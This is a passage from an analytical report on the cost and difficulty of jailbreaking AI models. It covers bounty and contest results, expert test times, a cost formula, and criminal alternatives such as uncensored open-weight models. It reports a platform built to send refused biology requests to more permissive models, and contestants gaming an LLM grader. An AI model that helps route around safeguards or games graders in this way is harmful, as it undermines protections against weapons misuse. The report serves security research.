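Anthropic's account appears to conflict with that of Hughes and colleagues, probably in large part because they selected cases differently. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, and describes one French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 of 42 target organisations with Claude's help. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of anything like this and advise policymakers not to panic. A company picking out its most striking cases will find the few people who gain a lot from AI, while researchers reading thousands of forum threads will mostly find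 people who gain little. Both can be right, though Hughes and colleagues point out that the security industry has a commercial reason to make the threat sound large.

### Why alternatives limit the price of a jailbreak

An attacker refused by one company's model can try another's, which is often the obvious choice because prices and safeguards differ so much. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and warned that attackers could shop around.

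Anthropic documented a group doing this. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The request had come through an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Refusals annoyed the platform's customers, so its developers had built a system to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developers returned within days. They then changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test to check that questions Claude would normally refuse never reached it. Switching providers was evidently easier than finding a jailbreak for every blocked request.

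An open-weight model is another option. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, such models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and many need no work because somebody has already removed the refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped 17,104 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and classed 11,598 as uncensored. They inferred this mostly from how each model descended from others, then tested a random 84, and all of them would produce harmful content. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads. The most popular, with 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its makers released without moderation, so most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime.

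The researchers did find some criminal interest in such models. Three underground forums had 32 related listings, and experienced users were posting scripts and instructions for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT.

Criminals often do not need a model, because they can easily find ready-made scripts online. AI reduced the labour involved in the cyber operations Anthropic described, but the company acknowledges that none of them depended on an entirely new technique.

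These alternatives put a ceiling on what a jailbreak is worth. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $1,000 from a phishing campaign written by the best available model. If an open-weight model would write equally good emails for $20 of rented computing, the fraudster should pay at most $20 for a jailbreak, however well it works. If the open-weight emails would bring in only $600, using them would leave a profit of $580, and the jailbreak is worth up to $420. If no other tool can do the job, it is worth up to the full $1,000. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of arrest and the chance that the seller is a fraud.)

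This may be why the 2023 services faded. Their sellers were competing with free jailbreaks, and later with free models. It also limits what a provider achieves by strengthening its safeguards. Once a jailbreak costs more to find than the ceiling, a rational attacker will switch to the next best alternative. The provider has then protected its own product, but has reduced harm only to the extent that the alternative is less useful to the attacker.

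Stolen accounts work differently, because the safeguards still apply to whoever is using them. The thief gains free computing and a cover identity, which make each jailbreak attempt cheaper and account bans less of a deterrent. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and charge the owner. Buying a stolen key is risky, though. Anthropic found a group selling discounted "Claude" access that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

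### When only the strongest model will do

The upper limit on a jailbreak's value rises with the gap in capability between the best model and the best unrestricted one. That gap hardly matters for writing a phishing email, but it may account for nearly all of the jailbreak's value when the task is at the limit of what AI can do.

Some attackers think the strongest model is worth a lot of effort. One Russian-speaking criminal group wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen routes, and in four days attacked about thirty AI companies, but did not get access.

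A case from biology suggests how much an attacker loses by using a weaker model. A researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but the estimate is plausible because neither model could do expert-level biology. Still, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them and presumably found them useful.

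The evidence on open-weight models is thinner. The forum users in Hughes and colleagues' study thought these models were far worse than commercial chatbots, but they were often judging models they could run on their own computers. A government or a well-funded gang can rent servers to run much larger ones. The forum users were also mostly interested in code and fraud, so their complaints provide almost no evidence about weapons. A proper test would compare an open-weight model with a leading closed model on the same dangerous tasks, with the safeguards removed from both.

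Copying may also be narrowing the gap. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, many of which are open-weight. It says Alibaba used the answers to train Qwen. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in this argument. If Anthropic is right, a frontier provider that blocks every dangerous question may still help produce an unrestricted substitute by answering harmless ones.

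For any given task, a jailbreak of a leading model is worth most before a downloadable model can do the same thing. After that, attackers would mostly switch to the downloadable model, even if the leading model's safeguards were perfect.

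## Prize competitions and bug bounties: what a crowd finds when it is paid

Forum posts and market listings show what people chose to make public. A company that offers prize money also learns how many people tried, roughly how long they worked and how many failed. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, which cover several versions of the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

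### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic ran its first programme over two months through HackerOne, which manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and a Claude model graded most of the applications for skill, effort and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had some experience of jailbreaking. Sharma and colleagues counted only 183 of them as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

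The task was to find one jailbreak to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic paid according to how many of the questions Claude answered in a report. For most of the programme, contestants learned which of the answers they submitted had passed and could try once more.

Contestants sent in 113 reports, of which 28 were off-topic, invalid or superseded. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best contestant reached six by combining several reports.

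The researchers estimated effort by dividing time into short blocks and counting a person as working during any block in which they sent a query. They set the block length so that the totals matched the hours 69 contestants had reported in a survey. This gave a total of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active contestant on average. The "3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually quotes is a cautious figure near the bottom of that interval, though contestants may also have exaggerated their hours in the survey.

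This was a good result for the classifiers, but the system was a prototype too strict to sell, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this because they were testing the classifier, though a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

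Many of the partial successes also scored higher than they deserved. A language model graded each answer by checking it for key facts, and contestants learned to exploit this. Some asked vaguer and more innocent versions of the questions. Others got Claude to write at such length that some of the key facts were bound to appear. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they judged many of them much less useful than an unguarded model's. The scores therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help people got. But the contestants may have been capable of more than they showed, because they had less reason to look for a real jailbreak when they could earn money by fooling the grader. Anthropic also paid in full for answers with half the detail, so contestants gained nothing by improving an answer beyond that.

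### A week open to everyone

In February 2025, Anthropic put a newer and much less strict version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. On the third day, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

Four entrants passed all eight levels of Anthropic's seven-day jailbreak challenge, all of them in the last two days. One, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The other two used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic rewarded all four, paying $55,000 in total.

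Anthropic counted 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. That is also the number of people who passed the first level, so the count probably excludes everyone who tried and failed to pass it.

Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told people immediately whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week, whereas in normal use it could have retrained them and investigated suspicious accounts. The seven-day limit, however, made the demonstration harder, because a real attacker could keep trying.

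The two tests used similar amounts of labour, and finding one universal jailbreak is not very different from finding none. The system had also changed between the tests, so the results don't show that the public was better at finding jailbreaks than the invited contestants, or that the prizes made the difference.

### Four systems and 21 flaws

Anthropic kept running bounties as it redesigned the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The oldest has separate classifiers for requests and answers, and the next has the "exchange" classifier, which checks both together. The two-stage system adds a first stage that uses less compute, and the final system uses a probe as that first stage. The table shows the number of high-risk flaws, meaning jailbreaks that drew answers to more than five of the eight questions at half detail.

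| System | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by the rate in the fourth column and conclude that the final one is the most robust. The last column shows why this ranking is uncertain. It gives the range of true rates compatible with each count, assuming that flaws turn up independently and at a constant rate per query, so that the number found follows a Poisson distribution. Finding 13 flaws, for example, would be unsurprising if the expected number were anywhere between 6.9 and 22.2. Dividing those limits by 695,000 queries gives 10 to 32 flaws per million.

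All four intervals overlap heavily. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate to 10.1 per million, higher than the rates of the two systems before it. If the older system and a newer one were equally easy to break, a gap at least as favourable to the newer one as the gap observed would still appear 11% to 25% of the time, depending on which newer system is compared.

The three newer systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. A difference that large in their favour would occur by luck between 4% and 5% of the time. The redesign probably helped, but the data don't show which of the three new systems is best.

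Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if flaws were independent and queries were a steady measure of effort. One person can find several flaws, or reuse an idea from an earlier campaign. Contestants sent the final system about 114 queries per estimated hour of work, nearly two a minute, so scripts probably sent many of them. Someone who automates a bad idea adds thousands of queries to the total and makes the system look stronger.

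The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave contestants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for more detailed answers, but cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. A contestant whose jailbreak worked on six of the eight questions therefore had less reason to report it, even though each such report would have counted as a high-risk flaw.

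Contestants found some universal jailbreaks. Four of the 13 flaws in the older system let them get answers to all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give, and the people who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such flaw, which took 100 hours to find. For the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no contestant's jailbreak answered every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, so some may have passed the half-detail test. Nobody passed that test on the final system in about 1,736 hours of work.

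The only high-risk flaw in that final system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum depends on the number of discoveries, since 13 flaws give 13 chances for somebody to be quick and this system had only one. The average discovery time for the two-stage system was 33 hours, slightly longer than the final system's single result.

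The successful contestant spent 30 hours, but all the contestants together spent 1,736 hours, about 58 times as much, to find one flaw. If you know you are very good at this, 30 hours is a fair guess at how long a jailbreak would take you, but if you have no idea how good you are, your expected time is closer to 1,736 hours. Published discovery times nearly always cover only the people who succeeded, so they leave out most of the work.

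In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty crowd had already sent that system 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that matched an unguarded model on every question. The crowd's failure was a poor guide to what a few well-equipped experts could do, which weakens the case for treating any of these results as a measure of security.

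### Contests across many models

Anthropic's bounties pay people to attack one defence, while other contests let them attack models from many companies at once. The online competition HackAPrompt and a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, both held in 2023, were early examples of these broader contests. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, now runs them regularly on a platform called the Arena.

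*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a prize competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools, without knowing which company's model was behind each agent. Some attacks were jailbreaks typed directly into the chat, and others were prompt injections. Gray Swan divided $171,800 among people who broke the most agents, did so fastest or were first to break one, and used several leaderboards so that contestants of different abilities had something to aim for.

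The organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late in the contest and warn that this may have inflated its measured attack success rate. By then, contestants had presumably practised for weeks and built up a stock of attacks that worked on other models. A safeguard's score in such a contest depends partly on what its attackers learned beforehand.

A later Arena contest dealt only with prompt injection. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people held 271,588 chats, submitted 67,634 attacks for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The "attack success rate" could therefore mean 12.8% of submissions or 3.2% of chats. The rate per submission is higher because people could see how an agent had responded before deciding whether to submit.

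Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, also on prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that contestants in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, broke some open-weight Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. He says AI companies have since made their models much more robust. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, because the attacker may have to set up a web page or forum post for the agent to find.

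Fredrikson therefore thinks that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's Discord server at its height. The number has not fallen, but he says it would have if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested. His company sells testing to AI developers, so he has some reason to present skilled testers as scarce. But he also says that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, which goes against that commercial interest.

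### How few people succeed

Success in these contests is very uneven. Of the 339 people who passed at least the first level of Anthropic's public demonstration, only four passed every level, a little over 1%. In the first bounty, 183 active contestants produced nine reports in two months that answered more than six questions.

Prize rules often concentrate the money among the top few contestants. When Nasr and colleagues ran a contest for human attackers, they offered $8,000 for first place and $250 for seventh. The winner received 55% of the money for the top seven, and the first three places received 89%. A contestant who expected to come tenth had little financial reason to continue, except for a $200 prize for the shortest working attack on a particular challenge, which they would lose if somebody found a shorter one.

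Organisers also find it hard to predict who will do well. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. This is an advantage of open contests over hiring, since few security companies would have thought to interview a lawyer. Anthropic, by contrast, used applicants' answers about their experience to decide whom to invite to its first bounty.

The uneven distribution makes contest results depend on luck in a way that total hours conceal. Suppose one person in a hundred has the knack of breaking a given system, and everyone else would fail however long they tried. A bounty with 183 active contestants would have about two such people on average, but there is a 16% chance that it would have none. The organisers would then record thousands of hours of testing and no jailbreak, and doubling everyone's hours wouldn't change the result. (One in a hundred is an assumption, though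 the demonstration makes it a plausible one.)

### What happens when the reward goes up

Companies have responded to stronger safeguards by offering more money. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of raising rewards for jailbreaks. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, which studies Google's programme for ordinary software flaws.

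In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in one of its bug bounty programmes from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade without a substantial change. Payments for the least important targets stayed the same. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using two other Google programmes with unchanged rewards as controls.

They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% rise in pay brings 10% more flaws. The monthly number of all flaws rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3, while Google's average payment rose 177%, giving an elasticity of about 0.2.

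By contrast, reports of flaws in Google's most sensitive systems rose from about one every three months to roughly three a month after rewards increased. The elasticity was 7.24, although with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. For reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good, it was 1.34, also with a wide interval. For flaws they rated as high or critical severity, it was only 0.24. Money seems to have changed where people looked and how carefully they wrote up their findings more than how severe the flaws were.

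The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of very productive ones appeared, and existing participants moved towards more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant. Incidental finders come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the effort of writing it up. Professionals treat the work as a source of income and go where the pay is best. A larger reward makes little difference to incidental finders but can attract or redirect professionals.

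These elasticities are rough. Wang and colleagues warn that other events may have affected the results, and their test for a sudden jump in the number of flaws was statistically significant for the most sensitive systems but not for the total. They also had to use the average amount Google paid, which rises when people send in better flaws as well as when the price list changes. In the comparison programmes, average payments rose by 76% with no change in the price list.

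If the same pattern holds for jailbreaks, doubling a reward won't attract twice as many people, but it may attract a few who are likely to succeed. That fits the uneven distribution of success in the AI contests, and it supports Anthropic's decision to move money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. I am less sure of the size of the effect, because Google's participants could choose among many products and kinds of flaw, and a large reward could draw them from one to another. A biology bounty has a single difficult target, and OpenAI accepts only people who apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

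Larger rewards can also attract worthless reports that reviewers have to read. Wang and colleagues report that AI report-writing tools sharply increased reviewers' workload across the industry in 2025. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes. Jailbreak bounties have an advantage here because organisers can rerun a submitted jailbreak to see whether it works.

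### Payouts, costs and prices

A company decides how much to offer for a jailbreak, and the reward can be far above or far below the cost of finding one. If a company pays $35,000, that doesn't mean an attacker would have to spend about that much.

Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. The public demonstration worked out at about $15 an hour. Suppose a contestant's time is worth $50 an hour. The 3,700 hours spent on the demonstration would then be worth $185,000, more than three times what Anthropic paid. Yet a winner who needed 40 hours would have given up $2,000 worth of time and might have received $20,000. The payout is too low to cover the crowd's work and much higher than the winner's cost. (The wage and the 40 hours are invented.)

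People accept such poor average pay partly because they enjoy the work, as the early jailbreakers did, and partly for the reputation; Anthropic, for example, published its winners' names. A criminal organisation couldn't offer testers public credit and would probably have to pay them even for the hours in which they found nothing. Bounty payouts may therefore be lower than what such an organisation would have to pay for the same discoveries.

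The reward also doesn't measure what a jailbreak is worth to a criminal. Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 is more than the $28,325 that WormGPT's two traced addresses received in nearly two months. Reporting a universal jailbreak still may not be more profitable than selling it, because a company pays once and a criminal seller can keep charging customers until a patch arrives. The two amounts were also paid for different things. WormGPT's customers wanted malware and phishing emails, while Anthropic was paying for answers about weapons, which have no visible market price.

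Wang and colleagues note that software exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell them, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes do, but only for a small selection of flaws. If brokers began buying universal jailbreaks on those terms, a $50,000 reward would be small by comparison.

Rewards also reflect a company's priorities, so a flaw that earns three times as much isn't necessarily three times as hard to find or three times as damaging. In *Security on the path to AGI*, OpenAI announced that it had raised its top payment for security flaws in its own products and infrastructure from $20,000 to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports another increase in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The new maximum is more than three times OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

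### When nobody claims the prize

A claimed prize shows that a system can be broken, but an unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence that it can't be. If Anthropic had closed its public demonstration after five days, it could have announced that hundreds of people had failed to break the system, but there were four winners two days later.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of work on Anthropic's final system, but that doesn't rule out a small team finding one within a month. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate per hour, a result of zero rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every 580 hours. (The chance of finding nothing falls to 5% when about three discoveries are expected, and 1,736 divided by three is roughly 580.) Four people working full time would put in 580 hours in less than four weeks. For the first bounty, with its 4,720 hours, the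 equivalent limit is about one every 1,600 hours.

These calculations assume that every hour is equally productive, which is doubtful because success was concentrated among a few entrants. They also cover only the people who entered. Someone who intends to use a jailbreak has no reason to enter, and neither does a skilled tester who can earn more elsewhere or who dislikes the non-disclosure agreement. Automated tools could also raise the rate, as the experts who broke the two-stage system showed.

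A programme's rules determine what a lack of winners can mean. OpenAI's general safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that merely make a model rude or get it to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. Most of what hobbyists share would probably earn nothing there, so a month with few awards doesn't show that the forums have run out of jailbreaks.

Changes in results over time are also hard to interpret. If Fredrikson is right that fewer people can now attack the strongest models, prizes may go unclaimed for longer, partly because safeguards have improved and partly because fewer capable people are trying. A company could separate these causes by publishing the number of active contestants, their hours and their past results with each outcome. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward, it didn't say how many people had tried for the previous one, how long they had spent or whether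 anyone had won it.

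## Expert testing: hours and dollars to break a model

The result of a bounty depends on who enters, but a professional team can attack one model after another and compare how hard each is to break. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, measures that difficulty in hours of expert work, while FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in Berkeley, California, measures it in dollars.

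### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

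The tester spent the ten minutes finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the second model. The ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent developing the public jailbreak, which may have been days. An attacker would leave out that time too, since published jailbreaks are free. But 40 times is probably too high an estimate of how much harder the safeguards had become to break from scratch.

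The figure may be too low in another respect. Xander Davies, the institute researcher who gave the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, says his team develops more sophisticated attacks every time defenders make progress, so the testers may have needed seven hours even with better methods than they had for the first model. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

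The comparison also covers only two models, which is too few to show a trend. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but the institute doesn't name the models or say whether the same company made both. Davies reports that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others' took about five hours. If the two models came from different companies, part of the rise could be a difference between companies.

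The institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, so the hours measure how much work a jailbreak took, not whether one was possible. The tests cover models released up to October 2025 and are not direct evidence about today's models.

At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, seven hours of a tester's time would cost $700. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical weapon-maker, with a budget of just under $30,000, could easily afford that. The difficulty would be finding an expert willing to do the work, because the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

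### Why some models and subjects are easier to break

The time also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies says that one team, attacking one model, needed five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. This is better evidence than the comparison over time, where the model, the testers' methods and perhaps the company all changed.

The UK AI Security Institute gives two reasons for such gaps. Companies often design an extra monitor for one category of request, which leaves the others much less protected. A category with few harmless uses is also easier to block without disrupting ordinary customers. Protection was also uneven within categories, and models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

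Better models don't seem to come with better safeguards automatically. Davies recalls that people once thought a smarter model might understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. To check, the institute used results from a 2025 contest on attacking AI agents, which it sponsored with Gray Swan. It compared how well each model resisted a selection of the contestants' attacks with the model's score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. The R² was 0.097, so a straight line through the data accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

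Davies describes the trend as slightly positive. Even that slight trend may not be caused by capability, since the companies with the strongest models may also spend the most on protecting them. The contest included prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, so the figure reflects both.

A more capable model can even be easier to jailbreak if it understands a language or encoding that its separate monitor doesn't, much as Wei and colleagues warned. The institute concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much work a company puts into building and testing it.

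### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 combinations

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI wanted to compare companies' models under the same conditions, so they automated most of the attack. They collected 67 techniques, largely from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and rewrote most of them because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts in circulation. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, while the others add to it, disguise it or follow up on the model's first answer.

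These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,500 combinations. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500 by hand. All the attacks were static. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Half the requests asked for dangerous technical detail without giving a purpose, and the other half made the harmful aim obvious.

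Trying every combination on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts across four models. The researchers instead used three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required success on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

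The first stage needs only 240,000 attempts and screens out very few of the effective combinations. If attempts are independent, a combination that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, compared with 6% for one that works on 20%.

A language model graded each answer on compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. The researchers took the expected content from answers by a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. This suggests that a model anyone can download would already answer these requests, though perhaps less well than the models tested.

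To check the grader, five members of the team labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly passed only 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the successes. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would therefore score about 69% on average, below the 75% bar, so the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

The grader's miss rate was highest in biology, where it missed a third of the successes, compared with 11% in cyber. This makes a result of zero harder to interpret in biology than in cyber. The miss rate can't be uniform across biology tests, because ten of the hand-picked combinations passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. With a uniform miss rate of a third, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67%.

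### Which models broke

In July 2026, researchers using random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted a combination if it passed in at least one domain. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the two weaker models, the combinations the expert chose by hand were universal far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's 500 combinations (77%) were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert chose techniques that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model or domain. None of the 500 passed on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

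The expert's choices and the random ones tended to do best on the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten pairings of a weak model with a domain, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A company could therefore use cheap random tests to find where its safeguards are weakest, but those tests would badly underestimate how often a skilled person gets through.

No combination was universal in biology on any of the four models. One likely reason is that all four companies' services blocked most biology requests before the model began to answer. The researchers measured this by sending the requests without a jailbreak. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests but no more than 3% in any other domain. Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five domains.

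Defences other than such blocking can also work. OpenAI's service stopped few of the requests about chemicals or explosives at that stage, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak for those topics either. Its refusal training or some later check must have stopped the attacks. By contrast, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests without any jailbreak when the researchers asked each one ten times.

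A newer model from the same company was not always safer. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology, where it had no universal jailbreaks, but it had as many or more in every other domain. In another FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. An unchanged public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked.

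*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), an August newsletter from the security vendor F5, also ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on models released since then. In November 2026, the success rate for biological misuse was 2.9% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. One success is far less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros.

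The rate was higher in biology than in chemistry for both models and for a third, GPT-6.2 Sol. Biology may no longer be the best-protected subject on the newest models, or Gray Swan's biology attacks may be better than its chemistry attacks.

### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would expect to spend before finding one universal jailbreak in a given domain. They multiply four numbers:

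cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt is what the provider charges for one request and its answer. A candidate is one combination of techniques. The attacker first screens each candidate with eight attempts and discards it if fewer than half succeed. The remaining candidates get up to 103 attempts in total. The researchers chose that number so that an attacker would rarely accept a jailbreak with a true success rate of only 75%, but would accept one with a true rate of 85% four times out of five.

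The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both steps. The correction is 1 if the successful candidates share no techniques, and it rises as they share more.

Suppose an attempt costs 3 cents, and an attacker has 1,000 candidates, of which 10% pass the screen. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. If 20 of the 1,000 would pass both steps, the attacker has to go through about 50 to find one. With a correction of 2, the cost is $0.03 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $52.50. An attacker who skipped the screen and gave every candidate 103 attempts would pay about $309. (All these figures are invented.)

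Screening saved about as much in the real estimates. It reduced the cost of a chemical jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102.

The last factor is hard to justify as part of a search cost. If 20 candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker picking at random will need about 50 picks to find one, whether the 20 are versions of one idea or 20 different ideas. Similarity matters more to the provider, because a single patch might stop all 20 versions. Without this factor, the cost in the example would be half as much.

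The dollar amounts also depend heavily on the settings. Changing only the number of screening attempts moves Grok 4.5's median cost across the five domains from $122 to $925. Oddly, the estimated cost falls when the researchers require a jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests, partly because the formula then requires fewer attempts to confirm one. But the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. They present the dollar figures as a way to compare models and warn that an attacker without their tools should not treat them as actual prices.

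### Why the published prices differ

The formula gives these costs for one universal jailbreak in each domain:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
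| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The headline figures of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These figures imply that the researchers spent about $3,700 on Grok to find 63 and $5,000 on Gemini to find 18.

The headline figure is therefore an average over a large batch, while the table gives the estimated cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak for one domain. The table's figures are also higher because they include the near-duplicate correction, a penalty for borderline candidates and more attempts to confirm each success.

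*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives a third kind of figure, $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5. This seems to be another simple average, limited to one domain. It can be lower than the overall average because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts once in each domain but only once in the total. If researchers spend $100 in each of two domains and find ten jailbreaks that all work in both, the average is $10 in each domain and $20 overall.

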